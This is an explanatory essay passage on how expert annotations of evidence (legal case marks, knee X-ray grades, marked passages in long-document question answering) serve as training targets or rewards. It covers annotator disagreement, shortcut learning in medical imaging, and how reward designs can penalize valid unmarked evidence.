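κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

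The average kappa was 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Values ranged from −0.03 to 0.56, and only 13 of the 76 pairs scored above 0.4. Highlights from lay annotators can differ with age and ethnicity, but these annotators were specialists in the same field of law who had helped write their own instructions.

On average, a case had 2,764 words, of which Ichim marked 485 and the other expert 373. These averages and the kappa of 0.24 suggest that about 150 words were marked by both, or roughly a third of Ichim's marks and two-fifths of the other expert's.

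Models agreed with the experts even less than the experts agreed with each other. Giving a model the text of the relevant article raised its F1 score for predicting violations from about 66% to 74%, but its kappa stayed at about 0.12 with Ichim and 0.10 with the other expert. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models might be right for the wrong reasons. That is plausible given the cues described above, but the models' kappa should be compared with the 0.24 between the experts rather than with perfect agreement.

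### Errors and legitimate readings

Xu and colleagues worked with the two experts to classify the possible reasons for disagreement. Most of these are fairly clearly either errors or legitimate readings, though the researchers did not sort them that way.

| Reason for disagreement | What happens | Is one expert wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Normative uncertainty | The law allows more than one argument for the same ruling | No |
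| Subjectivity | Training and experience lead experts to read a case differently | Not usually |
| Change over time | The case law or the expert's own view changes | Not necessarily |
| Narrative unclarity | The facts are repetitive or confusing | Not usually |
| Incomplete allegation information | The experts do not know exactly what the applicant alleged | No, but they may be answering different questions |
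| Noise | An expert is careless, or the software gets in the way | Yes |

The researchers expected little carelessness from the two experts, because they had worked closely with both. Incomplete information had the clearest effect. The court's database often lists only the main allegations, and average agreement was 0.086 on the allegations it had left out and 0.278 on the rest. Agreement was also lower on Article 6, which has many parts, and in cases with more paragraphs. Xu and colleagues conclude that the disagreements came mainly from underspecified information. Better instructions would probably help but would be unlikely to remove most of the disagreement, because even 0.278 is low.

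The evidence on legitimate differences is harder to interpret. The experts agreed more on cases that had divided the judges (0.344) than on unanimous ones (0.218), perhaps because the law had since been settled. Xu and colleagues also report higher agreement when the experts predicted different rulings, and suggest that the experts chose the same facts but interpreted them differently. However, their description of how they coded this variable implies the opposite result. Judges who hear the same case can reach different conclusions, and *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (2024) found that models' confidence corresponded only weakly to the split in the judges' votes.

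Some disagreement may come from repetition in the text rather than from different views of the law. When a text repeated a fact and one mention was enough for the legal assessment, the lawyers were instructed to mark only one, typically the first. For example, a court may extend someone's detention several times for the same reasons. An expert or model that marks the third mention instead of the first has found the right fact but gets no credit for overlap.

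### What happens to a minority reading

If two competent experts mark different facts, a reward for matching one of them penalizes the other. With the averages above, the second expert's marks would have an F1 score of about 0.36 against Ichim's. The rule He and colleagues used for checking claims gives credit only for finding more than half of the marked evidence. Under a similar rule, each expert would fail when scored against the other.

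Developers who collect marks from several experts have to decide how to combine them. Suppose an applicant complains that a civil case took too long. Two lawyers mark paragraph A, which describes eight adjournments. A third marks paragraph B, which shows that nine years passed between the claim and the judgment. Assume either paragraph would be enough to support finding a violation. The table gives the model's F1 score under four rules for combining the marks.

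| Model selects | Majority vote | Pooled marks | Average over the lawyers | Best match with any lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Majority vote removes the minority reading just as it removes a careless mark, with no way to distinguish the two. Pooling keeps the minority reading but treats A and B as parts of one answer, so it penalizes a model that makes a complete case from either. Keeping the marks separate and averaging the scores makes B worth half as much as A. Only the best-match rule gives full credit for either route, but it would give the same credit for copying one lawyer's mistake.

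With two experts, a majority vote depends on how it treats ties. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2024) keep a word only if more than half of the annotators marked it, so both experts must have marked it (*To Aggregate or Not to Aggregate. That is the Question*). *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) keeps a word if at least half marked it, so one expert is enough, which is the same as pooling both experts' marks.

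Kurniawan and colleagues compared training on majority-vote marks with training on each lawyer's separate marks, using requests for legal help in Australia. About five lawyers read each request and marked the text that showed which area of law it involved. A BERT-based model found exact passages better after training on majority-vote marks (an F1 score of 18.2% against 11.8%), but the two methods scored almost the same on individual words. With the stronger DeBERTa, the gap on exact passages shrank to less than a point. The researchers had tuned both versions to match the majority vote, which may have favored training on it.

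A model may never give the minority reading, even if the marks are kept separate in training. If two-thirds of the examples mark A and one-third mark B, a model that learns these proportions and selects whatever is more likely than not will always choose A. One solution is to tell the model whose reading to give. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) does this for judgments about whether one text supports another, training a model to predict each annotator's label and explanation separately.

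Two studies of hate speech also compared ways of combining annotators' marks. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) found that training on every word marked by any annotator mostly worked better than training only on words marked by all of them, so the disputed words evidently contained useful information.

Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, also tried graded marks, which give a word more weight the more annotators chose it. With one method of training attention on English posts, accuracy was 69.6% with majority vote, 67.4% with pooled marks, about 68.5% with graded marks and labels, and 65.9% with random words. But on Portuguese comments, random words and majority vote both gave 90.4%, so which words were marked may have mattered little there.

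### Judging the evidence instead of matching it

None of these rules gives credit for a sound argument from facts that no lawyer marked. To do that, someone would have to judge the model's evidence directly, which Namazov and colleagues tried on ten cases in which the court had found a violation. Expert A knew the ruling and marked the facts that supported it. Two algorithms, MaRC and ISR, extracted the text that seemed to influence a trained model most. Expert B then read each set of extracts without the rest of the case and judged whether it supported a violation and whether it was enough to infer one.

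ISR's extracts failed both tests in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's failed both in seven. Namazov and colleagues describe Expert A's marks as "far more sufficient", but give no count. Length alone does not explain the difference, since Expert A marked fewer tokens in total than MaRC did (3,959 against 5,183). Expert A chose whole paragraphs or long passages, while the algorithms often produced fragments such as "stated that, based".

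These failures do not prove the model reasoned badly. MaRC did best on the deletion tests of faithfulness, so its extracts probably included much of what the model relied on. But Expert B noted that the extracts sometimes cut off important facts mid-sentence. Experts can't tell whether the evidence came from a shortcut or a sound alternative route if they can't read it.

Experts may agree more easily when judging evidence than when marking it. In a pilot study on five cases, four experts judged whether individual extracts supported the ruling. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.73 for MaRC and 0.53 for ISR, compared with the 0.24 that Xu and colleagues found for marking. This comparison unfairly favors judging, because more than 90% of the extracts were unsupportive and many were obviously meaningless.

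Judging is also expensive. The expert work cost thousands of euros, which limited the main study to ten cases. Training would require judgments on thousands of attempts. Namazov and colleagues tested whether language models could replace Expert B, using three open-weight models that are now well behind the best available. The models' agreement with Expert B, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.23 to 0.40. That is too low and too uncertain to use their judgments as a reward, though stronger models might do better.

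## Knee X-rays: what radiologists grade and what patients feel

Experts can't mark a sign that their whole field overlooks, or give a model credit for using it. Finding such a sign requires a measure of the right answer that doesn't come from the experts. Knee osteoarthritis, a disease in which the joint gradually breaks down, has such a measure because radiologists grade the X-rays but patients report their own pain.

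The Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study funded by the US National Institutes of Health, collected both knee X-rays and patients' reports of pain. It enrolled 4,796 people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at risk of it, and annual examinations began in 2004. Some researchers have used the X-rays to argue that the standard grade misses real causes of pain, and others have used them to train networks that "predict" whether a patient drinks beer.

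### What the standard grade records

The Kellgren–Lawrence grade dates from 1957 and runs from 0 to 4. Radiologists look mainly for bony spurs at the edges of the joint, a narrowed gap between the bones, and sclerosis, which is unusually dense bone. A grade of 2 or more counts as osteoarthritis. Although the grade is a single number, training on it has a similar effect to training on marks drawn on the image, because it rewards the network only for detecting what the radiologist counted.

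The X-ray grade is a poor guide to pain. The Osteoarthritis Initiative measured pain with a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, where 100 means no pain and 86.1 or lower is a common cutoff for significant pain. In the test data from *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain* (Hill, Byrum and colleagues, 2023), 710 of 3,668 knees with a grade of 0 had significant pain by that cutoff, while 88 of 327 knees with a grade of 4 did not.

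Researchers have usually attributed this mismatch to causes outside the knee, such as stress or other illnesses. The explanation affects treatment, since surgery can only help with causes inside the knee.

### Training on pain instead of the grade

Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) tested another explanation, that the X-ray shows causes of pain the grade leaves out. They trained and tuned a neural network on X-rays from 2,877 people to predict each patient's pain score, then tested it on X-rays from another 1,295.

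They were particularly interested in why Black patients reported more pain than other patients, by 10.6 points on average. To see how much of this gap a measure of severity could explain, they fitted the equation

pain score = a + b × group + c × severity

Here b is the gap that remains between patients with the same severity. The researchers calculated it once using the radiologists' grade to measure severity and once using the network's prediction. They did the same for patients with lower incomes and for those without a college degree.

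| Gap | No adjustment | Adjusted for the grade | Adjusted for the network's score | Explained by the grade | Explained by the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 10.6 points | 9.7 | 6.1 | 9% | 43% |
| Income | 4.2 points | 3.5 | 2.9 | 16% | 32% |
| Education | 5.3 points | 4.9 | 3.7 | 8% | 30% |

The difference was clearest for the racial gap in pain, of which the network explained more (95% confidence interval 33% to 56%) than the grade did (3% to 16%). Neither measure predicts an individual patient's pain well, since the network explained 16% of the variation in pain and the grade explained 10%.

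Training the network to predict the grade would have made this signal harder to find. Suppose two knees both have a grade of 1, but one patient has a pain score of 95 and the other 60. The correct answer would be the same for both knees, and the network would be penalized for predicting different values for them. A network that learned the grade perfectly would explain 9% of the racial gap, just as the grade does, and more data or a better network would only bring it closer to that figure.

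Pierson and colleagues did not discard the radiologists' knowledge, however. The network had to predict 19 features that radiologists had recorded, including the grade, as well as the pain score:

loss = (pain − predicted pain)² + λ × Σ (feature − predicted feature)²

The sum runs over the 19 features, and the researchers chose λ to make the pain predictions as accurate as possible. The network was trained to predict these features in addition to pain, and never received them as input. This encouraged it to learn what radiologists look for without penalizing it for also using other signs of pain.

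The radiologists' features may not have been essential. Hill and colleagues trained a similar network on pain scores alone, and it explained 14% of the variation in pain. The comparison is rough because their network used a cropped, low-resolution image of one knee, while the earlier one used more detailed images of both knees.

Hill and colleagues also point out that their method recognized 404 of the 710 painful knees with a grade of 0. That number means little unless we also know how many painless knees the method flagged. With a slightly different cutoff, which counted scores below 90 as painful, their network wrongly flagged 39% of the knees that scored 90 or higher.

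The first network also seems to have done more than find a better way to weigh familiar features. Together, the 19 features accounted for 73% of the variation in its scores, but adjusting for them hardly changed how strongly those scores predicted pain. However, radiologists recorded most of the features only for people who developed osteoarthritis in at least one knee, and the researchers entered zero for everyone else. Some of the apparently new signal could therefore have come from familiar features that nobody had recorded.

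The problem seems to extend beyond an old grading scale. About a fifth of the observations also had radiologists' readings of MRI scans, which show soft tissue as well as bone. For these observations, the MRI readings explained 2% of the racial gap, while the network's score, still based only on X-rays, explained 52%.

### Refried beans and beer

A network can also find signals in these X-rays that have nothing to do with knees. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer, though there is no medical reason for a knee to show what someone eats or drinks. They used more than 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, according to Medical Economics (2024). Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* calls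 the accuracy surprising, while *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* (2026) calls it moderate.

The networks used race, gender, the city where the X-ray was taken and the model of X-ray machine, according to Ocean State Media's *Dartmouth study shows AI could be double-edged sword in medical research*. If people in one city drink more beer, and the city's X-ray machine leaves a recognizable texture in its images, a network can predict beer drinking from that texture.

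The same shortcut could work for pain. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained a network that identified an X-ray's clinical center with over 95% accuracy, and found that patients' characteristics and outcomes varied significantly between centers. Their network had the same basic design, ResNet18, as both networks that predicted pain.

Similar problems occur elsewhere in medicine. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026), which presents a tool for detecting shortcuts, lists networks that used chest drains as a cue for collapsed lungs and the scanner as a cue for hip fractures. Chest drains treat collapsed lungs, so a network that relies on drains will be least useful for patients who haven't yet been diagnosed.

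These results show that it's risky to treat an unmarked signal as a discovery just because it predicts the outcome. People can dismiss the beer signal because they already know that beer doesn't show up in a knee, but they can't use prior knowledge to judge an unfamiliar sign of pain. Penalizing a network for using anything radiologists haven't marked might block some shortcuts, but it would also block any new sign of disease.

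### Telling a blind spot from a shortcut

To show that experts have a blind spot, a study needs an outcome that the experts didn't supply. Both pain studies had one, because patients supplied the pain scores. If the outcome had been the radiologists' grade, every disagreement would have counted as the network's mistake. (Human reference solutions in mathematics can be wrong too, but other people can check the steps.) An independent outcome isn't enough, though, because the answers about beans and beer didn't come from radiologists either.

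The outcome also has to reflect the disease. Knee replacement does so only partly, though it may look more objective than pain. Gillani, von Eisenhart‐Rothe and colleagues (2026), in *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, found that models predicted surgery better than they predicted worsening joints or symptoms, but caution that surgery also reflects access to care.

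Testing at other sites can reveal that a network relies on local equipment or patients. Pierson and colleagues trained their network on four of the study's five recruitment sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. On average, it explained 13% of the variation in pain, only slightly less than before, and 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grade. Most of the signal therefore can't come from recognizing the site. But all five sites shared a study protocol, so this test wouldn't detect reliance on a cue common to all of them.

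Hill and colleagues put no patient in both the training and test sets, but did not hold out any sites for testing. Dartmouth Health's account of the beans and beer study doesn't mention a test at new sites.

An entirely separate set of patients would be a harder test, but few researchers in this field use one. Of the 33 studies of worsening knee osteoarthritis that Gillani and colleagues reviewed, 32 trained models on data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, and only 27% tested their models on outside data. The median AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.81 on internal tests and 0.75 on external ones.

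The remaining approach is to adjust for suspected confounders, other factors that could link the image to the outcome. Pierson and colleagues adjusted for site, visit, age, sex, weight, past injuries, smoking, drinking and several other factors. The coefficient linking the network's score to pain fell from 0.94 to 0.77, so these factors explained some but not most of the relationship. Researchers can adjust only for factors that someone has recorded.

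Hill and colleagues tried to prevent shortcuts by cropping each image to a 14-centimeter square around the joint. That removes labels and markers near the edge, but not differences in image texture between machines. Attempts to remove the confounders in the beans and beer study had little success. Hill told Dartmouth Health that a network prevented from learning one cue would learn another it had not used before.

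Many researchers also check which parts of an image influence a network's prediction. Pierson and colleagues covered small areas of each X-ray in turn and found that, in the example they show, the joint and its surroundings had the most influence. This makes it unlikely that the network relied on a label in the corner, but *Mask of Truth* (2025) warns that a network can focus on the correct region and still use the wrong feature. The network that predicted refried bean consumption also produced maps of important regions.

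### Could the network have recognized race?

Race needs a separate check because a network that could recognize it might seem to explain the racial gap without finding any cause of pain. A network that recognized only race would not reduce the gap in the equation above, because c depends on differences between patients in the same group, and that network would give every patient in a group the same score.

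A mixture would be harder to detect. The remaining gap equals

total gap − c × (difference between the groups' average severity scores)

If the network detected race as well as real signs of pain, it could predict more pain for Black patients than their knees justified. The difference in average predicted pain would grow, and the network would seem to explain more of the gap than it should.

Pierson and colleagues retrained the network without any Black patients to study the value of diverse training data. The experiment also helps here because this network could not learn that Black patients reported more pain. It still explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, or roughly a fifth of the gap. Networks trained on equally large but diverse groups explained, on average, 4.9 times as much as the grade.

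The result without Black patients is good evidence that the grade misses something real. The researchers attribute the additional gain to learning from a diverse group. This is plausible because some signs of pain may be more common in Black patients, but a racial cue could also have contributed. The 43% figure is therefore less certain than the conclusion that the network explained more than the grade did.

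### Objections to pain as a target

Hill and colleagues note that for people of this age, a change of less than about 20 points in pain score may be measurement error. This error limits how well any network can predict an individual's score. But random errors largely cancel out in the average of a large group, so a gap of 10.6 points between groups can still be real.

Radiologists' grades predict knee pain better when people are asked about it more than once. *Comparing image analysis approaches versus expert readers* (Minciullo, Parkes and colleagues, 2018) used a separate dataset, the Multicenter Osteoarthritis Study, in which people answered the same question about knee pain three times over about two weeks. Features graded by radiologists predicted a single answer with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.67 and consistent answers with an AUC of 0.74. Part of this improvement probably came from leaving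 out people whose answers changed, who may be harder to classify.

Minciullo and colleagues also found no sign that radiologists overlook features related to pain. Their automated system, which measured the shape and texture of the bones, reached an AUC of 0.73 for consistent pain, no better than the radiologists' features. The system was simpler than a deep neural network and may have missed signs that one would find. The radiologists also had an advantage, because the comparison used 36 of their measurements from two views of the knee. Radiologists may be able to see some of the information that the standard grade, a single number, leaves out.

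A more basic objection is that predicting pain from an X-ray doesn't show what causes the pain. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (Grote and Keeling, 2022) argues that Pierson and colleagues assume the unexplained pain comes from inside the knee without giving a causal explanation. Stress or physically demanding work could also be responsible.

The objection is strongest for causes that an X-ray can show only indirectly. An X-ray can't show stress, but it can show signs of body weight or age that may be more common in people under stress. Demanding work is less clearly an alternative to knee damage, because it may cause pain by damaging the knee. In that case, the damage would be valid evidence for the network to use, even if the job was the original cause.

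Pierson and colleagues say they don't know which features their network used. They found that a worse score predicted severe pain at later visits, even among patients who started with the same pain. It also predicted a slightly faster rise in the radiologists' own grade. This suggests that at least part of the signal relates to the disease, although a confounder that persists over time could have a similar effect.

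### Patients the grade may overlook

The mismatch between pain and X-ray grades also appears in ordinary medical care. *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes* (Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) used a computer to sort 20,030 patients at a large US health system into three groups by age, grade, pain and other illnesses. The high-pain group had an average pain score of 8.1 out of 10 and an average grade of 2.5, compared with 4.0 and 2.9 in the group with the most joint damage. Black patients made up 54% of the high-pain group and 29% of the group with the most damage.

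Patients in the high-pain group were less likely to have a knee replacement over a given period, even after adjustment for pain, grade, age, sex and race. This doesn't show that their grades left out damage in the knee, since their pain could have had other causes. The grades came from a deep-learning model, so anything the Kellgren–Lawrence scale leaves out could also be missing from the data.

Pierson and colleagues estimated how eligibility for surgery might change if doctors used their network's score instead of the grade. Under a simple rule that required both severe pain and severe osteoarthritis, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified would rise from 11% to 22%. The researchers had no data on whether surgery would relieve the additional patients' pain. A trial that measured this would test the network better than further comparisons with the grade.

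## Rewards for finding the marked passages in long documents

People can read an unmarked passage and judge whether it answers a question, whereas they can't check an unfamiliar sign of pain by looking at an X-ray. Long documents are therefore a good place to see how much valid evidence the marks leave out. To answer a question about a book or scientific paper, which can run to tens of thousands of words, a model has to find a few relevant passages. Some developers now reward models for finding the passages that people have marked.

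In *LongRLVR*, which Chen and colleagues published in March 2026, training works as follows:

1. The developers divide each document into numbered passages (64 in the training data).
2. The model reads the question and the whole document, lists the numbers of the passages it considers relevant, and then answers.
3. The reward depends on whether the answer is correct and on how well the list matches the marked passages.
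4. The model makes eight attempts at each question, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely.

### Why a reward for the answer teaches little about passages

When Chen and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, the model soon stopped getting better at finding the marked passages, and its accuracy leveled off too. They explain this with a bound on how strongly the answer reward can teach a model to select a given passage:

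learning signal ≤ p × (1 − p) × d × q

Here p is the probability that the model selects the passage, and d is the most that the passage can add to the expected reward. The last term, q, is the probability that the model has also selected the other passages that make this one useful.

Suppose an answer needs four passages, the model selects each independently with probability 0.1, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. The chance of selecting the other three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so the signal for selecting the fourth is at most 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.00009. If the model instead earned 0.25 for each marked passage it selected, regardless of the others, the signal would be 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.0225, or 250 times as strong.

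Chen and colleagues assume that the answer reward depends only on which marked passages the model selects. They concede that a model may sometimes answer correctly from "alternative supporting evidence", but in their equations, selecting an unmarked passage never makes a correct answer more likely.

The result changes when there is more than one valid route. In the lighthouse question, the model can answer from sentences 1 and 2 together or from sentence 4 alone. If it selects each sentence with a probability of 0.1 and answers correctly whenever its selection is sufficient, the answer reward gives a signal of about 0.089 for sentence 4 and 0.008 for sentence 1, because sentence 4 doesn't depend on another sentence. An answer-only reward would therefore favor the shorter route, while a reward for matching the marks discourages it.

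### What each attempt earns

The full reward is

r = r_ans + η × F + (1 − η) × r_ans × F

where r_ans is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. F measures how well the listed passages match the marked ones:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

Chen and colleagues set β to 2, which weights recall more than precision, and η to 0.1. A correct answer then receives a reward of 1 + F, and a wrong answer receives 0.1 × F. The table applies these formulas to the lighthouse question, where the annotator marked sentences 1 and 2.

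| Sentences listed | F | Reward if the answer is correct | Reward if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 0.91 | 1.91 | 0.09 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Listing sentence 4 as additional support lowers the reward only slightly, because the reward emphasizes recall, but listing it alone halves the reward for a correct answer. A model that lists sentences 1 and 3 instead earns more. They don't contain the answer, but the model can still read the rest of the text when it answers. A model that lists everything also earns more than one that lists only sentence 4. With 4 marked passages out of 64, listing all 64 gives an F of 0.25, so a correct answer earns 1.25.

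Because a correct answer from sentence 4 earns less than the maximum, training can make it less likely. Suppose the model makes four attempts. Two answer correctly from the marked sentences, one answers correctly from sentence 4, and one lists the marked sentences but gives the wrong answer. They earn 2, 2, 1 and 0.1, an average of 1.275. The correct answer from sentence 4 is 0.275 below average, so training makes it less likely. If the reward depended only on the answer, the attempts would earn 1, 1, 1 and 0. The correct answer from sentence 4 would then be 0.25 above average, and training would make it more likely.

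With this reward, a correct attempt that uses only unmarked passages scores below the group's average when the group has more correct attempts with perfect lists than wrong attempts. Early in training, most attempts at a hard question fail, so the reward usually reinforces the alternative route. As the model gets better at answering from the marked passages, the reward begins to discourage that route.

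### Large gains, and a decline without the answer reward

Chen and colleagues trained three models on 46,000 questions and tested them on three sets of questions about long documents. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Training | RULER-QA | LongBench v2 | LongReason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Answer reward only | 67.80 | 32.4 | 49.62 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | With passage reward | 80.33 | 36.2 | 53.23 |
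| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | Answer reward only | 66.90 | 32.4 | 69.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | With passage reward | 78.67 | 38.6 | 79.22 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-1M | Answer reward only | 73.17 | 39.8 | 72.33 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-1M | With passage reward | 88.90 | 46.5 | 78.42 |

The passage reward helped every model on every test. The answer-only reward left the largest model slightly worse than before training, when it scored 75.20 on RULER-QA and 40.2 on LongBench v2. If the passage reward also suppressed some valid alternative routes, the harm was much smaller than the benefit on these tests.

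A different experiment makes it less likely that gains like these come simply from changing the weight on the answer. *CoEM* (2026) trains a model that reads documents in chunks and keeps evidence in memory. With the answer's weight held fixed, feedback about evidence raised the answer F1 score by 4.5 points on one dataset and 5.6 on another.

Neither project ran a control in which irrelevant passages were marked. The closest experiment in *LongRLVR* compared training examples of different quality, as rated by a language model. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 38.6 on LongBench v2 after training on the best-rated examples, 36.6 with median ones and 34.8 with the worst. Even the lowest of these scores was above the 32.4 it reached when trained on the best-rated examples with the answer-only reward. But the ratings covered the question and answer as well as the marked passages, so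 the comparison doesn't show how much the choice of passages mattered.

Chen and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model with the passage reward alone. It became very good at finding the marked passages, but its score on LongBench v2 rose quickly and then declined. A model can therefore keep selecting the expected evidence while getting worse at answering. The answer reward in the full method prevents this decline. However, the model can still read the whole document when it answers, so a deletion test would help show whether it relies on the passages it lists.

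### Marks written by a language model

For each document in *LongRLVR*, a program grouped passages with similar content. A large language model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, then wrote questions and answers about individual groups and chose the passages that each answer needed. The same model rated the results, and the developers kept only the best question for each document, provided it scored at least 9 out of 10.

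This procedure can miss alternative routes because the language model could mark passages only from the group it was writing about. Grouping similar passages should catch many repetitions of the same fact, but it is less likely to catch a passage that supports the answer in a different way, since that passage may belong to another group.

The marks can also include more than an answer needs. One sample question, about J. A. Mitchell's *The Last American*, asks why a fictional people called the Mehrikans disappeared after winning a naval battle. The marked passages are 3, 29, 59 and 61. Passages 3 and 29 both mention the climate, and the paper's explanation of the answer uses only 29, 59 and 61. A model that listed only those three would have an F of 0.79, so it would earn 1.79 for a correct answer instead of 2.

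### Several acceptable sets of evidence

Human annotators also miss evidence, but a dataset can record more than one route. FEVER, the collection of factual claims introduced earlier, stores several sets of evidence for a claim where annotators found them. Each set contains only the sentences needed to support or refute the claim. Under the scoring rules in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*, a system gets credit for a correct "supported" or "refuted" label only if it also provides at least one complete set.

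The annotators' guidelines give two routes to the claim "George Washington was a soldier, born in 1732," and a system can provide the evidence for either. According to the guidelines, the opening sentence of his Wikipedia page is enough by itself, though the sentence as printed has no birth date, perhaps because some text was lost in processing. The other route combines a sentence about his command of the Continental Army with one that gives his date of birth.

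For the lighthouse question, this rule would accept sentences 1 and 2 or sentence 4, but not 1 and 3. It would also accept all four sentences, since the main FEVER score does not penalize extra evidence. The system that finished second in the 2018 competition had an evidence precision of only 22.16%. Developers who used the rule as a training reward would need another way to stop a model from listing every sentence.

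The rule protects only recorded routes, and annotators left some out because of their instructions. When several entries were equally relevant, such as films in a list, their instructions were to "just select the first". The lawyers who marked human rights cases had a similar instruction about repeated facts.

Thorne and colleagues examined this effect in their own system, which gave the correct label for 50.91% of test claims, but for only 31.87% when it also had to provide the recorded evidence. They reviewed 961 of its failures and found that in 210 (about 22%) it had retrieved valid evidence that annotators hadn't marked. Missing marks therefore explain some of the failures, but in 58% of the reviewed cases the system had found no correct evidence. New evidence isn't always reliable either. In five cases it contradicted the recorded evidence, for example because two Wikipedia pages gave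 different ranks for the size of Pakistan's economy.

The review of the competing systems' evidence, mentioned in the first section, covered 618 claims. Volunteers found 308 new sets of evidence for claims already labeled as supported or refuted, and 280 of these sets were single sentences. These numbers probably overstate how often evidence is missing across the whole dataset, because the organizers sampled more of the claims that many systems had failed on.

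The volunteers also found that 87 claims labeled "not enough info" should have been labeled as supported or refuted. A system that found the missing evidence and drew the right conclusion would have been marked wrong on both the label and the evidence. Rewarding only the label would not have helped, because the annotators had based the labels on incomplete searches.

### One set of supporting facts

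*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains about 113,000 questions meant to require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. For each question, one worker read both paragraphs, wrote the question and marked a single set of "supporting facts", the sentences needed to answer it.

The dataset's joint score multiplies the precision of the answer by the precision of the evidence, does the same for recall, and combines the two products into an F1 score. A perfect answer that includes none of the marked sentences scores zero. Under this score, an answer to the lighthouse question from sentence 4 would get nothing, whereas *LongRLVR* would give it half of the maximum reward.

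One of the paper's example questions asks which band a Mother Love Bone musician had been in earlier, identifying him only as the member who died shortly before the album "Apple" came out. The worker marked five sentences, of which three are arguably enough. One names the band Malfunkshun, another identifies its singer as Andrew Wood, "later of Mother Love Bone", and the third reports that Wood died days before the album's planned release. The other two describe Mother Love Bone as a rock band and Wood as its frontman. A model that gave the correct answer and listed only those first three sentences would have perfect precision but a recall of 0.6, for a joint score of 0.75.

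People don't reliably mark the same sentences as evidence. Yang and colleagues had at least three more workers answer each of 1,000 questions and mark the evidence, then compared the original worker's response with the closest new one. The answers had an F1 score of 91.40%, but the answer and the evidence both matched exactly on only 52.30% of questions. They suggest that choosing supporting facts is inherently more subjective than answering.

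The marked sentences are still useful. When the researchers gave their model only those sentences, its answer F1 was 66.98%, compared with 58.28% when it had to find them among ten paragraphs. Training the model to identify the marked sentences helped much less, raising answer F1 from 56.19% to 58.28%.

Recent datasets built in a similar way have the same problem. *XHotpotQA* (2026), which tests question answering across languages, acknowledges that its evidence labels are "not logically exhaustive" and that a system may find another correct chain of facts. It suggests that a future version could accept alternative evidence that people have reviewed, or check whether the evidence a system provides supports its answer. In *ConRAG*, Bänziger, Laguna and colleagues (2026) turn existing questions into requests to explain how two people or things are related, but keep the original chain of facts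 as the target. These requests allow more correct answers than the original questions did. For example, a researcher might be connected to a company through a co-author whose startup the company bought, but also through a former job.

### Training that allows for unmarked evidence

Ni, Gardner and Dasigi (2021), in *Mitigating False-Negative Contexts in Multi-Document Question Answering with Retrieval Marginalization*, estimated how common alternative evidence is. They took 50 questions from IIRC, a dataset whose questions often require information from several Wikipedia pages, and looked for unmarked sentences with the same information as the marked ones. More than half of the questions had at least one such sentence in the same document. They did not search other documents, so the true figure could be higher. In one example, the unmarked sentence was better evidence because it stated the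 answer directly, while the marked one required a subtraction.

They then changed the training loss to give credit for other routes:

loss for the answer = −log Σ P(selecting evidence set C) × P(correct answer given C)

The sum covers several sets of evidence that the model ranks highly, whether or not anyone marked them. If sentence 4 leads the model to "Bergen", the model can reduce this loss by selecting sentence 4 more often. The researchers also kept the usual loss for matching the marks, so their method was a compromise between the two kinds of training.

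Adding this term raised answer F1 by 2.7 points on IIRC and 4.1 on HotpotQA. A model can evidently get better at answering without agreeing more with the annotators. On IIRC, the final system found slightly less of the marked evidence than a conventional system trained on the marks (67.5% against 67.9%), but its answer F1 was higher (50.5% against 44.3%). Training evidence selection and answering together accounted for some of that difference.

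The method must exclude bad evidence, but Ni and colleagues used rough checks to do so. For most questions, a set of sentences counted as valid if it contained the answer or numbers from which the model could calculate it. If the answer was Bergen, a sentence that mentioned Bergen for an unrelated reason would pass. For yes/no questions, every set counted as valid.

### Rewards that measure what evidence adds

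Two recent methods reward evidence without comparing it with the marks. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LongR*, have a model quote from the document as it reasons. A second language model, which does not change during training, then scores each quote:

reward = 1 − (surprise at the quote, given the question and document) / (surprise at the quote alone)

"Surprise" is the average negative log-probability of the quote's tokens. A quote earns a higher reward if the question and document make it much easier to predict. A random code in the document is almost impossible to guess without seeing the document, so quoting the code earns a high reward. A common-sense statement is fairly predictable even without the document, so quoting it earns less.

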